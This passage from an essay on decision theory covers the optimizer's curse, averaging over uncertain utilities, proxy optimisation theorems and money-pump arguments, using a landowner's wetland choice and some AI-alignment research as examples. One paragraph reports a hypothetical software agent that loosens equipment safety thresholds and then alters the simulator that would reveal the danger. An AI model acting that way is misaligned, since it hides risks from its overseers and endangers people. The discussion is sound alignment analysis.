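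The optimizer's curse is weaker when the actions differ more in true value. If three actions are worth −1, 0 and 1, someone who picks the action with the highest estimate finds the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. Smith and Winkler first published a figure of 0.22 for this case, but their *Correction* (2007) traced it to an error in their simulation. Errors that raise every estimate together do less harm, because they don't affect which action has the highest estimate.

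Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior over the true values. If the prior is normal with mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and the error has standard deviation σ, Bayes' rule gives

corrected value = *m* + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − *m*)

Someone who knew that all ten actions were worth 0 would set *m* and τ to 0, and the corrected value would be 0, with no disappointment. Someone who set τ to 1 would keep half of each estimate and still be disappointed by 0.77 on average, because the correction would be only half as large as needed. But if the true values did vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, that same correction would be exactly right: the highest estimate would average 2.18, and both the corrected value and the true value of the chosen action would average 1.09.

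The correction can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others, but when all are equally noisy it keeps them in the same order and changes only what the person expects. A commenter on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are very noisy and the highest is 60, so picking the highest label yields five fewer coins than picking the accurate one.

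Some of the landowner's estimates are also noisier than others. Suppose her weight of 0.9 on u1 is a quick guess, and more thought would typically move it by about 0.1. That would change the score for draining by 50 points and the score for farming the edge by only 1. Suppose she also believes the true scores of such projects average 20, with a standard deviation of 30. The correction then lowers draining from 50 to about 28 and leaves farming the edge at 39, so she should farm the edge. If she thought the standard deviation was 100, draining would fall only to 44, and she should drain. Her decision therefore depends on how much she thinks such projects vary in value.

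Another commenter objected that the corrected values are just a new batch of estimates with the same problem. The objection fails if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim also asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. The results of many similar decisions can supply the prior. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model, and a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a related correction for experiments that compare a treated group with a control group. An organisation that runs hundreds of such experiments can learn how large real effects usually are. The landowner has no comparable record, because nobody observes the true value of a wetland to compare with the estimate.

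### Mixtures of wrong utilities

Demski once argued that Bayesian reasoning prevents this kind of disappointment. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) he withdrew the claim and gave several reasons to distrust a prior over utilities. The first is that if every candidate utility function is slightly wrong, their weighted average is probably slightly wrong too. The average may be closer to the truth, but he sees no reason why it should remain a good guide when an agent optimises it very hard.

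We can test this on an example from the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The world has two valuable features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and its true utility is *x* + *y*. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20 and neither feature is below 0. Now suppose an agent has two candidate utilities, one on which only happiness matters and one on which only beauty does. Both are wrong. The agent maximises their weighted average:

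| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

Averaging two wrong utilities can therefore give the right answer, but only with the right weights. With moderately wrong weights, the agent still does better than it would with the first candidate alone. This is true here because the more the agent has of one feature, the more of the other it must give up to get another unit. If the limit were *x* + *y* ≤ 20 instead, the agent would leave beauty at 0 whenever beauty's weight was below one half.

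Demski's argument concerns the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, that the prior gives the true utility. Every candidate utility is scaled from 0 to 1. One action might score 1 on the true utility and 0 on the others, for a weighted average of *w*, while a second scores 0 on the true utility and 1 on the others, for an average of 1 − *w*. If *w* is below one half, the agent takes the second action and scores 0 on the true utility. If *w* is above one half and some action scores 1 on the true utility, the agent's choice must score at least 2 − 1/*w* on it. When *w* is 0.6, this guarantees only a third of the maximum.

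Armstrong replied that this is correct only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If it falls steeply when something important runs out, the average falls steeply too, and the agent will avoid the loss. Suppose the true utility has a weight of 0.1 and the other candidates are linear in the share of resources they receive. If the true utility is also linear, the agent gives it nothing. If it is the logarithm of its share, the agent gives it 11%, or 1% at a weight of 0.01. If it is linear but drops by 1,000 when its share falls below 5%, the agent protects that 5% at any weight above about one in 20,000.

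However, wrong candidates can also have steep losses. If a wrong candidate with a weight of 0.2 also drops by 1,000 unless it gets 97% of the resources, the agent can't satisfy both and will abandon the true one. A steep loss may also be too small to change the decision, which is why the landowner drains under averaging even though draining is a disaster under u2. Demski accepted that the kind of information Armstrong described would help, but doubted that it would solve the problem completely. He added that plausible candidates should overlap a good deal, because they are all meant to explain the same evidence about what people want. An agent would then find it hard to do well on most of them while completely failing one. Nobody has shown how much overlap is enough.

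### Realizability and calibration

All of this assumes that the true utility is on the list. Demski calls this assumption *realizability*, and many guarantees about Bayesian learning depend on it. Without it, more evidence may not help. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads a quarter of the time or three quarters of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail divides them by three. If the odds start even, they reach 59,049 to 1 when there have been ten more heads than tails. If the tossing continues forever, the agent will eventually become just as confident of the first hypothesis, and will keep switching between the two.

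Demski prefers a different standard, *calibration*, which means that nobody could improve the agent's estimates by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. The agent with the coin fails this test, since events it gives a probability of about 75% happen only half the time. A learner that checked its own record would correct this without having the right hypothesis. Calibration thus deals with much of the optimizer's curse, but it offers little protection against extreme actions, because the learner has rarely seen estimates as high as the ones it gives those actions and has had little chance to find out how wrong they are.

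Armstrong agreed that realizability is needed. He proposed defining the right utility as the result of a procedure that builds it from facts about human preferences. The right utility is then on the list of candidates by definition, provided the list is enormous. He also argued that the agent need not foresee every future problem, as long as it would recognise each one as a problem when it arose. This makes realizability easier to satisfy, but the doubt then applies to the procedure, which could leave out something that matters. Demski responded that people may not have a utility function at all, so it would be safer to design the learning process for the case where no candidate is right.

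### Optimising an incomplete proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when an agent's utility function omits something entirely. In its model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent her from having as much as she likes of all of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot optimises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

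Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of those attributes slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. In Neth's example, a robot that optimises only happiness reduces beauty to 0.

The second theorem gives the condition under which true utility falls without limit. For every level of utility, the set of states that the resources allow and that have at least that utility must be *compact*, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level of utility, optimisation ends at or below that level if the missing attributes can fall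 far enough. In Neth's example, if the lowest value for beauty were −10 instead of 0, happiness would rise only to 4.32 and true utility would fall to −5.68. Lowering the limit further could make true utility arbitrarily low.

Diminishing returns make the condition likely to hold. As an attribute increases, each further unit may add less utility or use more resources, while each unit lost from the attributes sacrificed for it reduces utility more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a content recommendation website whose utility depended on advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the community's well-being. Whichever two of these the proxy included, optimising it eventually reduced total utility.

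The condition can fail when the robot's trade-offs keep raising true utility. Suppose *x* + *y* can be at most 5, the true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. The robot drives *x* to its minimum. Each unit of *x* it gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much, so true utility rises too.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition for identifying when optimising a proxy does harm. It is too weak because true utility falls only if the attributes missing from the proxy can get bad enough. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, for example, true utility starts at 4, and a robot that optimises happiness alone raises it to 4.25. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and optimising a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

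Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some feature missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. By the first theorem, optimisation that settles on a final state must then leave the world worse than it began. The condition holds if happiness and beauty both start at 3, for a utility of 6, but fails if they start at 2. It depends only on how the utility function ranks states, so the exact numbers don't matter. He acknowledges that the result applies only to the long run and implies nothing about how soon things get worse.

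These theorems support a narrower conclusion than Demski's. They concern features that the proxy *omits*, whereas a Bayesian can give some weight to every feature she has thought of. In the version of Neth's example without lower limits, a weight of 0.01 on beauty would keep true utility at about 2. When each further gain in a feature takes more resources than the last, as it does here, the loss from a poor weight stays limited, while the loss from an omission grows as the agent becomes more capable. If resources rose from 20 to 20 million, an agent with a weight of 0.1 on beauty would still fall short of the best possible utility by 1.47. An agent that left beauty out would fall short by about 22, up from 2.39, even with beauty's lower limit restored to 0.

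That is a good argument for considering many candidate utility functions, but Neth points out that even a set of proxies can miss a feature that people can't measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as the robot works. If the proxy always contains the attributes that currently matter most and least for the resources they use, and the robot holds everything else constant, the world converges on the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires someone to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. He more modestly suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse. This needs much less information, but the harm may be delayed, or things may be getting worse for some other reason.

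### How much a safe proxy must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy must contain to be safe when a very capable agent optimizes it. They consider objectives that score outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Their agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. An agent that knows its environment well but optimises an arbitrary reward function is far more dangerous, because it can rearrange the world to suit a goal unrelated to what people want. They call performance *catastrophic* if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the performance of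 these two agents.

They proved that to stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward function:

(1/*p*) × KL(*s* ‖ *b*)

Here *s* is the safety threshold. The baseline *b* is the average true reward from optimising the best reward function chosen in ignorance, plus half its standard deviation. KL is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *s* and *b*. For any given outcome, we can average the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried over the environments the agent might face, and *p* is the highest such average for any outcome.

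The factor 1/*p* arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Suppose the outcomes fall into a thousand groups, and the environment makes only one group available. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. For the agent to be reliably safe, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in nearly every group, so the designer needs to supply about a thousand times as much information as for one group.

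With *s* = 0.5, *b* = 0.001 and *p* = one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits (half a megabyte), so the designer would have to answer at least 4 million yes-or-no questions. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. In their example of an agent that maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the agent might need a contingency plan with millions or billions of outcomes. For the bound to be that large, *b* must be almost unimaginably small, meaning that optimising an arbitrary reward function practically never leads to anything good.

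The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. This is the weakest part of the argument, because human values have structure. A short rule against killing people, for example, excludes an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to known groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that the bound may remain very large. But they still assume that rewards are independent between groups, and they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem shows that a safe proxy is hard to specify if values have almost no structure, and how much structure they have is an open question.

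The theorem also applies to a Bayesian agent that has stopped learning, because the agent maximises its mean utility, which is a single proxy. The theorem covers only objectives fixed in advance, so it does not apply to an agent that keeps learning. Marklund and colleagues mention such learning as a possible remedy.

They also found that a less capable agent can do better. Suppose a KL penalty keeps the agent close to the best policies available to someone with no information. Then, given any information, however little, there is a proxy and a penalty strength that make the agent do better than those policies, provided only that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*. It gives some support to limiting optimisation, as quantilizers do, but it does not determine how strong the penalty should be, and too weak a penalty would bring back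 the catastrophe.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can find the right limit on optimisation in advance. They review theorems showing that when errors have heavier tails than the true goal, further optimisation can be harmful, not just useless as in the results of Kwa and colleagues. Whether this applies depends on how the errors are distributed, which nobody can measure without being able to write down the true goal. This ignorance supports their conclusion that developers need a firm limit on optimisation, but it also makes that limit hard to set.

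### When to assume the worst

The worst-case rule fits best when there is a real opponent, such as the enemy who hid landmines from the driver. Suppose the driver has two equally good routes and the enemy has one mine. If the enemy can predict which route the driver will take, any fixed choice leads to the mine. Tossing a coin halves the risk. A driver who averages over a fixed prior about where the mine is would see no gain in tossing the coin, because a random mixture of two actions can't score higher than the better of the two. Demski therefore argues that resisting an opponent requires randomisation, which the simple advice to average over utilities leaves out. A prior that took account of the enemy would have to describe how the enemy responds to the driver's rule, as well as where mines tend to be.

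Searching for the best action tends to select actions whose utility is overestimated, as an opponent would, but it is usually much less harmful than an opponent. If a million actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 4.9 too high. An opponent who could choose the errors would make them as large as the rules allowed. Someone who knows how the errors are distributed can calculate the effect of the search and correct for it, so she doesn't need to assume the worst. She can't rely on that calculation when extreme errors may be common or the agent can create new errors by changing its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues describe a software agent that is supposed to reduce power cuts. It loosens the safety thresholds that shut equipment down, then alters the simulator that would have exposed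 the danger. The agent isn't malicious, but each step makes the proxy less accurate where the agent is using it.

Someone who plans for the worst case must still specify which errors are possible, and allowing too many can leave her without useful advice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that might do anything that increases the proxy, however wasteful. It could raise one attribute by a tiny amount while destroying a huge amount of another, so the best worst-case plan is to switch it off immediately, for a gain of zero. They call this result unsatisfying and go on to assume that the robot never wastes resources. Under that assumption, a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most guarantees an improvement, at least for small changes. The guarantee depends on ruling out some of the robot's possible behaviours, and whether that is justified is as much a matter of judgement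 as the choice of a prior.

A set of possible errors does require less than a prior in one way, because it contains no probabilities. But it has to include something about *which* actions are more likely to have large errors. If the landowner subtracted the same allowance for error from every action, their order would stay the same. Ben-Haim's version of robust satisficing makes this explicit. He measures how robust an action is by

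(estimated value − required value) / *s*

where *s* is the relative size of the error in that action's estimate. Suppose the landowner needs a value of 25 and takes *s* to be 50 for draining and 1 for the edge. Draining then has a robustness of 0.5 and the edge 14. If she thought the two errors were equally large, draining would be more robust. She no longer needs to know how much projects like hers vary in value, but she still needs the relative size of the errors, and that does most of the work in the Bayesian correction too.

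Sets are easier to specify when the decision doesn't depend on their exact boundaries. The landowner may not know whether draining is worth −50 or −5,000 under u2. The worst-case rule favours the edge at either value, whereas averaging favours draining at −50 and the edge at −5,000. This advantage disappears if she must also decide whether to include a far-fetched candidate, since a single one can reverse the worst-case rule's choice. The rule also depends on realizability as much as averaging does, because neither can guard against a harm that every candidate omits.

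### Evidence that would help

Some of this disagreement is about facts. A good way to test a prior would be to check it against a record of past decisions that lists the estimated value of each chosen action, the number of alternatives, and a later, more careful judgement of how good the result was. If the estimates, once corrected using the prior, matched the later judgements, even for the highest estimates and the longest lists of alternatives, that would support averaging for decisions of the same kind. If the results were still worse than the corrected estimates, and by more when there were more alternatives, the prior would be correcting the estimates too little.

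Researchers could also study how past lists of values turned out to be wrong by comparing the aims planners wrote down decades ago with what people later regretted. If most regrets concerned things the planners had listed but undervalued, better weights would have prevented much of the harm. If most concerned things nobody had listed, neither better weights nor a worst-case rule over the same list would have helped, and staying close to trusted behaviour would look more attractive.

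Marklund and colleagues' result suggests a third test, in which developers hold an agent's abilities fixed and measure how quickly serious failures become rarer as people supply more information about what they want. A rapid decline in failures would be evidence that values have enough structure for a reasonably short description to be safe. Kwa and colleagues could not settle this with their study of reward models because they measured the distribution of the scores, not the size of the errors in them.

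Such evidence would be least informative about the actions that matter most to this dispute. A very capable agent may find actions unlike any that people have tried, and a record of ordinary decisions gives little indication of how wrong the agent's estimates would be for those actions. The landowner is better off if other wetlands like hers have already been drained, since she can at least find out what their owners failed to consider.

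## Whether cautious rules rank actions consistently

A landowner who distrusts her weights may turn to a cautious rule, but that rule may also have faults. She can look for them by changing something that arguably should not matter, such as the units of her utilities, and checking whether the rule still picks the same action.

### Changing the zero and the unit

The landowner can add a constant to all of u2's values, or multiply them all by a positive number, without changing how u2 ranks gambles. In the table, the first number in brackets is the score of the action the rule picks, and the second is the score of the other action. For minimax regret, lower scores are better.

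| Change to u2 | Expected utility | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret | Ranking that u1 and u2 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drain (50, 39) | Edge (30, −400) | Edge (60, 430) | Edge above doing nothing |
| Add 500 | Drain (100, 89) | Drain (100, 40) | Edge (60, 430) | Edge above doing nothing |
| Multiply by 1.5 | Edge (40.5, 30) | Edge (40, −600) | Edge (60, 645) | Edge above doing nothing |
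| Multiply by 0.1 | Drain (86, 36.3) | Edge (3, −40) | Drain (43, 60) | Edge above doing nothing |

Adding more than 440 to u2 makes the worst-case rule switch to draining, because draining's lowest score then exceeds the edge's lowest score of 40. Multiplying u2 by more than about 1.26 makes averaging favour the edge, which has the same effect as raising u2's weight from 0.10 to about 0.12.

The worst-case rule's choice stays the same under both multiplications only because u2 gives draining a negative value and the edge a positive one. After the landowner has added 500, both values are positive, and multiplying u2 by 0.05 would switch the choice back to the edge, with a worst-case value of 26.5 against 5 for draining.

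The shared ranking therefore needs neither a common zero nor a common unit. Averaging and minimax regret need a common unit, and the worst-case rule needs both a common unit and a common zero. If the landowner knows how the two scales compare, multiplying u2 by 1.5 changes what is at stake, and her choice should respond to it. If she picked the scales for convenience, her choice may depend on an arbitrary scale.

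### Finding a common scale

One remedy is to measure each action by an amount of some good that every candidate utility function values. Cautious Expected Utility does this with money. The landowner could ask how much money, combined with doing nothing, would be exactly as good as each action. Suppose each $1,000 is worth one unit under u1 and two under u2. Draining is then worth $100,000 under u1 and −$200,000 under u2, and the edge is worth $40,000 and $15,000. Rescaling u2 no longer matters, because it multiplies the utilities of the actions and the money by the same factor.

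However, this assumes that a dollar is the right unit for comparing the candidates, and using another good as the unit can change which action minimax regret favours. Suppose a hectare of new woodland is worth one unit under u1 and 20 under u2. In money, the largest regret is $215,000 for draining and $60,000 for the edge. In woodland, it is 21.5 hectares for draining and 60 for the edge, so minimax regret now favours draining.

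In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord rescale the candidates themselves, which in their case are moral theories. They want theories with equal weight to have "equal say", meaning equal influence on decisions. *Range normalisation* gives every theory the same gap between its best and worst options. *Variance normalisation* gives every theory's values the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average.

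They give two arguments for variance. The first treats a theory as a point in space, with one coordinate for the value it assigns each option. A theory that assigns every option the same value has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such point. If this is straight-line distance, it is proportional to the standard deviation, and equal influence means equal variance. If it is the largest difference in any one coordinate, equal influence means equal range. The second argument compares theories to voters. It holds that giving any theory slightly more weight should improve the expected decision by the same amount, measured on that theory's scale. They prove that only variance normalisation achieves this.

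Critics reject range normalisation because of cases like this one. Someone gives 99% of her weight to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer at the door asks where her family is. Range normalisation makes the two theories' ranges equal, so lying is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, and she must tell the truth. She would have to do so even if she gave the second theory a weight of only 0.000001%.

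For the landowner, both methods make draining look better. If she equalises the ranges over her three options, averaging favours draining whenever the weight on u1 is above 0.625, compared with 0.878 before normalisation. If she equalises the variances instead, the threshold is about 0.60. Normalisation removes the information that more is at stake under u2, which was her main reason for caution.

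To allow for such differences in stakes, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance across all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely she was to face them before she had any evidence. A single decision can then matter much more under one theory than under another. But the landowner would have to know where draining a wetland falls among all the options she could ever have had. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that people often can't work this out, because they are describing what makes a choice correct, not how to make one.

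Normalising within each decision is easier, but it leads to cycles. When there are two options, every method gives each candidate the same gap between them, so the decision becomes a weighted vote. Suppose three equally weighted candidates rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Normalising this way also makes the landowner's threshold unstable. It would fall from 0.625 to 0.5 if she lost the option of leaving the wetland alone, even though she would never have chosen it.

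*Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that, unless one candidate dictates the result, no normalisation that respects unanimous preferences can be independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss an objection to giving theories equal influence, and partly disagree among themselves about it. The objection is that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly, so if more really is at stake under one theory, that theory should have more influence.

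### Adding an option

Minimax regret doesn't require the utility functions to share a zero point, but its choice can depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose a mining company offers to turn the wetland into a quarry, which is worth 500 under u1 and −6,000 under u2. The landowner would reject the offer under all three rules. But the offer raises the best available value under u1 from 100 to 500, so the edge's largest regret rises from 60 to 460. The largest regret for draining stays at 430, so minimax regret now selects draining.

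Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, point out that this cannot happen with a *dominated* option, one that is worse than some other available option in every state. Such an option never raises the best available value, so it leaves every regret unchanged. They propose a mirror-image rule that maximises an action's margin over the worst available option, and adding a dominated option can change how this rule ranks the others. They offer it partly to explain an experiment in which 36% of people chose a good pen over $6. When the experimenters added an ugly pen that hardly anyone wanted, 46% of another group chose the good pen.

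Gulko and Leung defend their rule for contests in which only the last competitor loses, such as running from a bear. In such a contest, the other options matter because competitors may take them. The landowner has no competitors, so she has no reason to change her mind because of a quarry she will never build.

### Diluting a choice

The worst-case rule also violates independence, the von Neumann-Morgenstern condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery leaves their order unchanged. Many people violate it too. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 95 people made two choices:

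1. $3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of $4,000.
2. A 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report that 80% of participants chose a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, and 65% chose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. More than half did both. The second pair offers the same prizes as the first, each at a quarter of the original probability. If $0 has a utility of zero, someone maximising expected utility compares *u*(3,000) with 0.8 × *u*(4,000) in the first choice and a quarter of each in the second, so no single utility function can favour $3,000 in one and $4,000 in the other.

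Two candidate utilities can, if the person values each option at its lowest certainty equivalent. The exponential and power functions that illustrated Cautious Expected Utility above are such a pair:

| Option | Exponential | Power | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $2,904 | $3,026 | $2,904 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $598 | $530 | $530 |
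| 20% chance of $4,000 | $583 | $535 | $535 |

The $3,000 option is better in both choices under the exponential function, and the $4,000 option is better in both under the power function. The cautious person switches because the exponential function gives the lower figure for the 80% chance, and the power function gives the lower figures for both diluted options.

Caution of this kind permits violations in one direction only. David Dillenberger called the condition *Negative Certainty Independence*. It states that for any lotteries *p* and *q*, any sure amount *x*, and any λ between 0 and 1,

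if *p* is at least as good as *x*, then λ*p* + (1 − λ)*q* is at least as good as λ*x* + (1 − λ)*q*

If someone doesn't prefer a sure amount to a lottery, mixing both with the same third lottery shouldn't make them prefer the option containing the sure amount, because the mixing removes its certainty. This condition allows the common pattern of playing safe in the first choice and gambling in the second, but rules out the reverse. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences, with more money always better, satisfy the condition exactly when Cautious Expected Utility can represent them.

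The model also fits the finding that people violate independence less often when the stakes are small. Of these two functions, the power function is more risk-averse for every amount below $1,000, so it always gives the lower figure there, and the person satisfies independence. But Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues knew of no direct tests of Negative Certainty Independence when they wrote in 2014. Even if the model perfectly described how many people choose, that wouldn't show that the landowner should choose the same way.

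### Abandoning a plan

The case against violating independence is clearest when choices come one after another. Suppose the government will draw lots between the landowner's farm and a neighbour's, and turn one of them into a nature reserve. There are two branches:

- With probability ½ it picks her farm, which is worth 0 under u1 and 1,000 under u2.
- With probability ½ it picks the neighbour's, and she then chooses between
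  - draining, worth 100 under u1 and −400 under u2, and
  - farming the edge, worth 40 under u1 and 30 under u2.

Before the draw, she can work out the expected utility of each plan under each candidate:

| Plan | u1 | u2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she keeps the farm, drain | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| If she keeps the farm, farm the edge | 20 | 515 | 20 |
| Pay 20 now for a contract to drain | 30 | 280 | 30 |

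By the worst-case rule, she should plan to drain, because the possible reserve raises the scores under u2 so much that both plans score lowest under u1. But if she keeps the farm, the reserve is no longer possible, draining has a lowest utility of −400, and she farms the edge. She abandons the plan she ranked highest, even though she had allowed for everything that happened.

If she foresees this, she knows that waiting will lead her to farm the edge, with a lowest utility of 20. A drainage firm offers her a binding contract before the draw. The fee is worth 20 units under either candidate, and the firm keeps it even if the government takes the farm. The contract's lowest utility is 30, so she signs. She could have carried out the same plan without the fee by waiting and then draining, which would have left her 20 units better off whichever farm the government picks and whichever candidate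 is right.

She has also given up units to avoid free information, since she could have waited for the result before deciding. The worst-case rule also undervalues information in a more ordinary way. If the reliable ecologist told her which candidate is right, she would be guaranteed only 30, which the edge already guarantees, so under the worst-case rule she should give up nothing for the answer. Under minimax regret she should give up as many as 60 units for it, and under averaging as many as 43.

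### Money pumps

The drainage contract is what philosophers call a *money pump*, a set of trades in which someone pays for what she could have kept for free, even though she knew from the start which choices she would face. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, constructs one against anyone who prefers A to B but reverses that preference when both are mixed with C. The landowner's contract has the same structure, where A is the edge, B is draining and C is the reserve.

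Someone who doesn't look ahead can lose money in a different way. In Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2*, a person holds a ticket that will save 15 lives if two coins both land heads. Before the first toss, she pays a dollar to swap it for a ticket that saves five lives if the first coin lands heads. If it does, she pays another dollar to swap the five lives for a ticket that saves 15 if the second coin lands heads. Half the time, she has paid two dollars for the same gamble her original ticket would have given her.

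*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) applies a similar argument to doubt about probabilities, with very weak assumptions. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed and a ball will be drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. An agent prefers a bet on heads to a bet on red, and a bet on tails to a bet on black. Someone offers to tell her for free whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black.

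If they match, heads and red win together, so she is indifferent between those two bets, and likewise between tails and black. If they don't match, heads wins exactly when black does, and tails exactly when red does. She must then find red at least as good as heads, or heads at least as good as red. If she finds red at least as good as heads, she will do so whatever she learns, although she prefers heads now. If she finds heads at least as good as red, she must also find black at least as good as tails, since black wins with heads and red with tails. She will then find black at least as good as tails whatever she learns, although she prefers tails now.

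Suppose the first case holds and she already has a bet on heads with a small fee attached. If she accepts the information, the fee will lead her to swap that bet for one on red, which she now likes less. So she pays a second small fee to avoid learning anything. Elga and Gustafsson assume that her preferences stay complete and transitive, that she ignores possibilities the evidence has ruled out, and that she predicts her own later choices. They do not assume that she would expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice, an assumption that critics of earlier arguments had found implausible. They also give a version of the argument for people who don't look ahead.

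Gustafsson also argues against incomplete preferences. A landowner who cannot rank draining against farming the edge may swap a permit to farm the edge for a permit to drain, and then swap that for a permit to farm the edge with a fee of 5. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they cost her 5 for nothing. This shows only that she may lose, so to show that she will, Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution, under which she should reject a course that might leave her with a worse version of what she could have had, unless it might also lead to something she prefers. That principle is easier to doubt than anything in the argument about independence, especially for someone who is confident that she won't make the second swap, and under Bewley's inertia she would not make the first one either.

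### Choosing a whole policy

The landowner can avoid the drainage firm's fee by choosing a complete plan before the draw and keeping to it. Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Buchak have defended this approach, called *resolute choice*. Her best plan under the worst-case rule is to drain if she keeps the farm, and she can follow it without paying the fee.

The reserve made draining look acceptable, but after the draw she has to drain knowing that there will be no reserve on her land. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice and assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. Her plan also depends on when she makes it. A second landowner who first heard of the draw after it was over would farm the edge, although both now face the same options with the same outcomes.

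A computer program can at least keep to a plan reliably. BROIL, for example, computes a robot's whole policy before the robot acts. A robot that followed this policy to the end would have no reason to give anything up to commit itself in advance. If it recomputed its policy after every step, as many planning programs do, it could abandon its plans as the landowner does.

### Whether exploitation matters

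Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility because they could otherwise be exploited. He accepts that there are exploitation arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but notes that nobody has found one for continuity. Someone who violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, a penny to avoid a 0.1% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. This may be unwise, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because each penny reduces the risk. An agent that ranks safety strictly above its task behaves like this, so exploitation arguments do not count against that design.

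Bales also doubts that immunity to money pumps is worth much. To exploit an agent, someone has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to offer the right trades. Anyone that determined could instead use fraud or threats, which also work on expected utility maximisers. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the one among the three candidates, yet they survive in competitive markets. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable when an agent describes the world in enough detail, and the effort spent pursuing immunity might do more good elsewhere, for instance in teaching the agent about finance.

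Bales's last point is that any behaviour maximises *some* expected utility. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back may seem to have cyclical preferences, but she may also value a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. The theory therefore rules out behaviour only if something limits which utility functions we may attribute to an agent. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation pushes AI systems towards maximising expected utility, mainly in the situations they are most likely to meet, but doesn't force them to become perfect maximisers.

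These doubts are about how often an inconsistent agent will lose, so they do not remove the inconsistency. The landowner can lose her 20 units to a firm that sells ordinary contracts, even if the firm isn't trying to exploit her. But draws of this kind are rare, and if she faces only one decision about the wetland, the argument gives her little reason to give up the worst-case rule. A more serious problem is that the rule gives no value to the ecologist's answer, since most people who are unsure what matters have some chance to find out.

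### Rules that avoid the reversal

Averaging with fixed weights avoids this inconsistency. A plan's average value is half the average value of her action if she keeps the farm, plus a constant for the reserve, so the best plan always includes the action she will favour later. Draining scores higher than the edge both before the draw (75 against 69.5) and after it (50 against 39).

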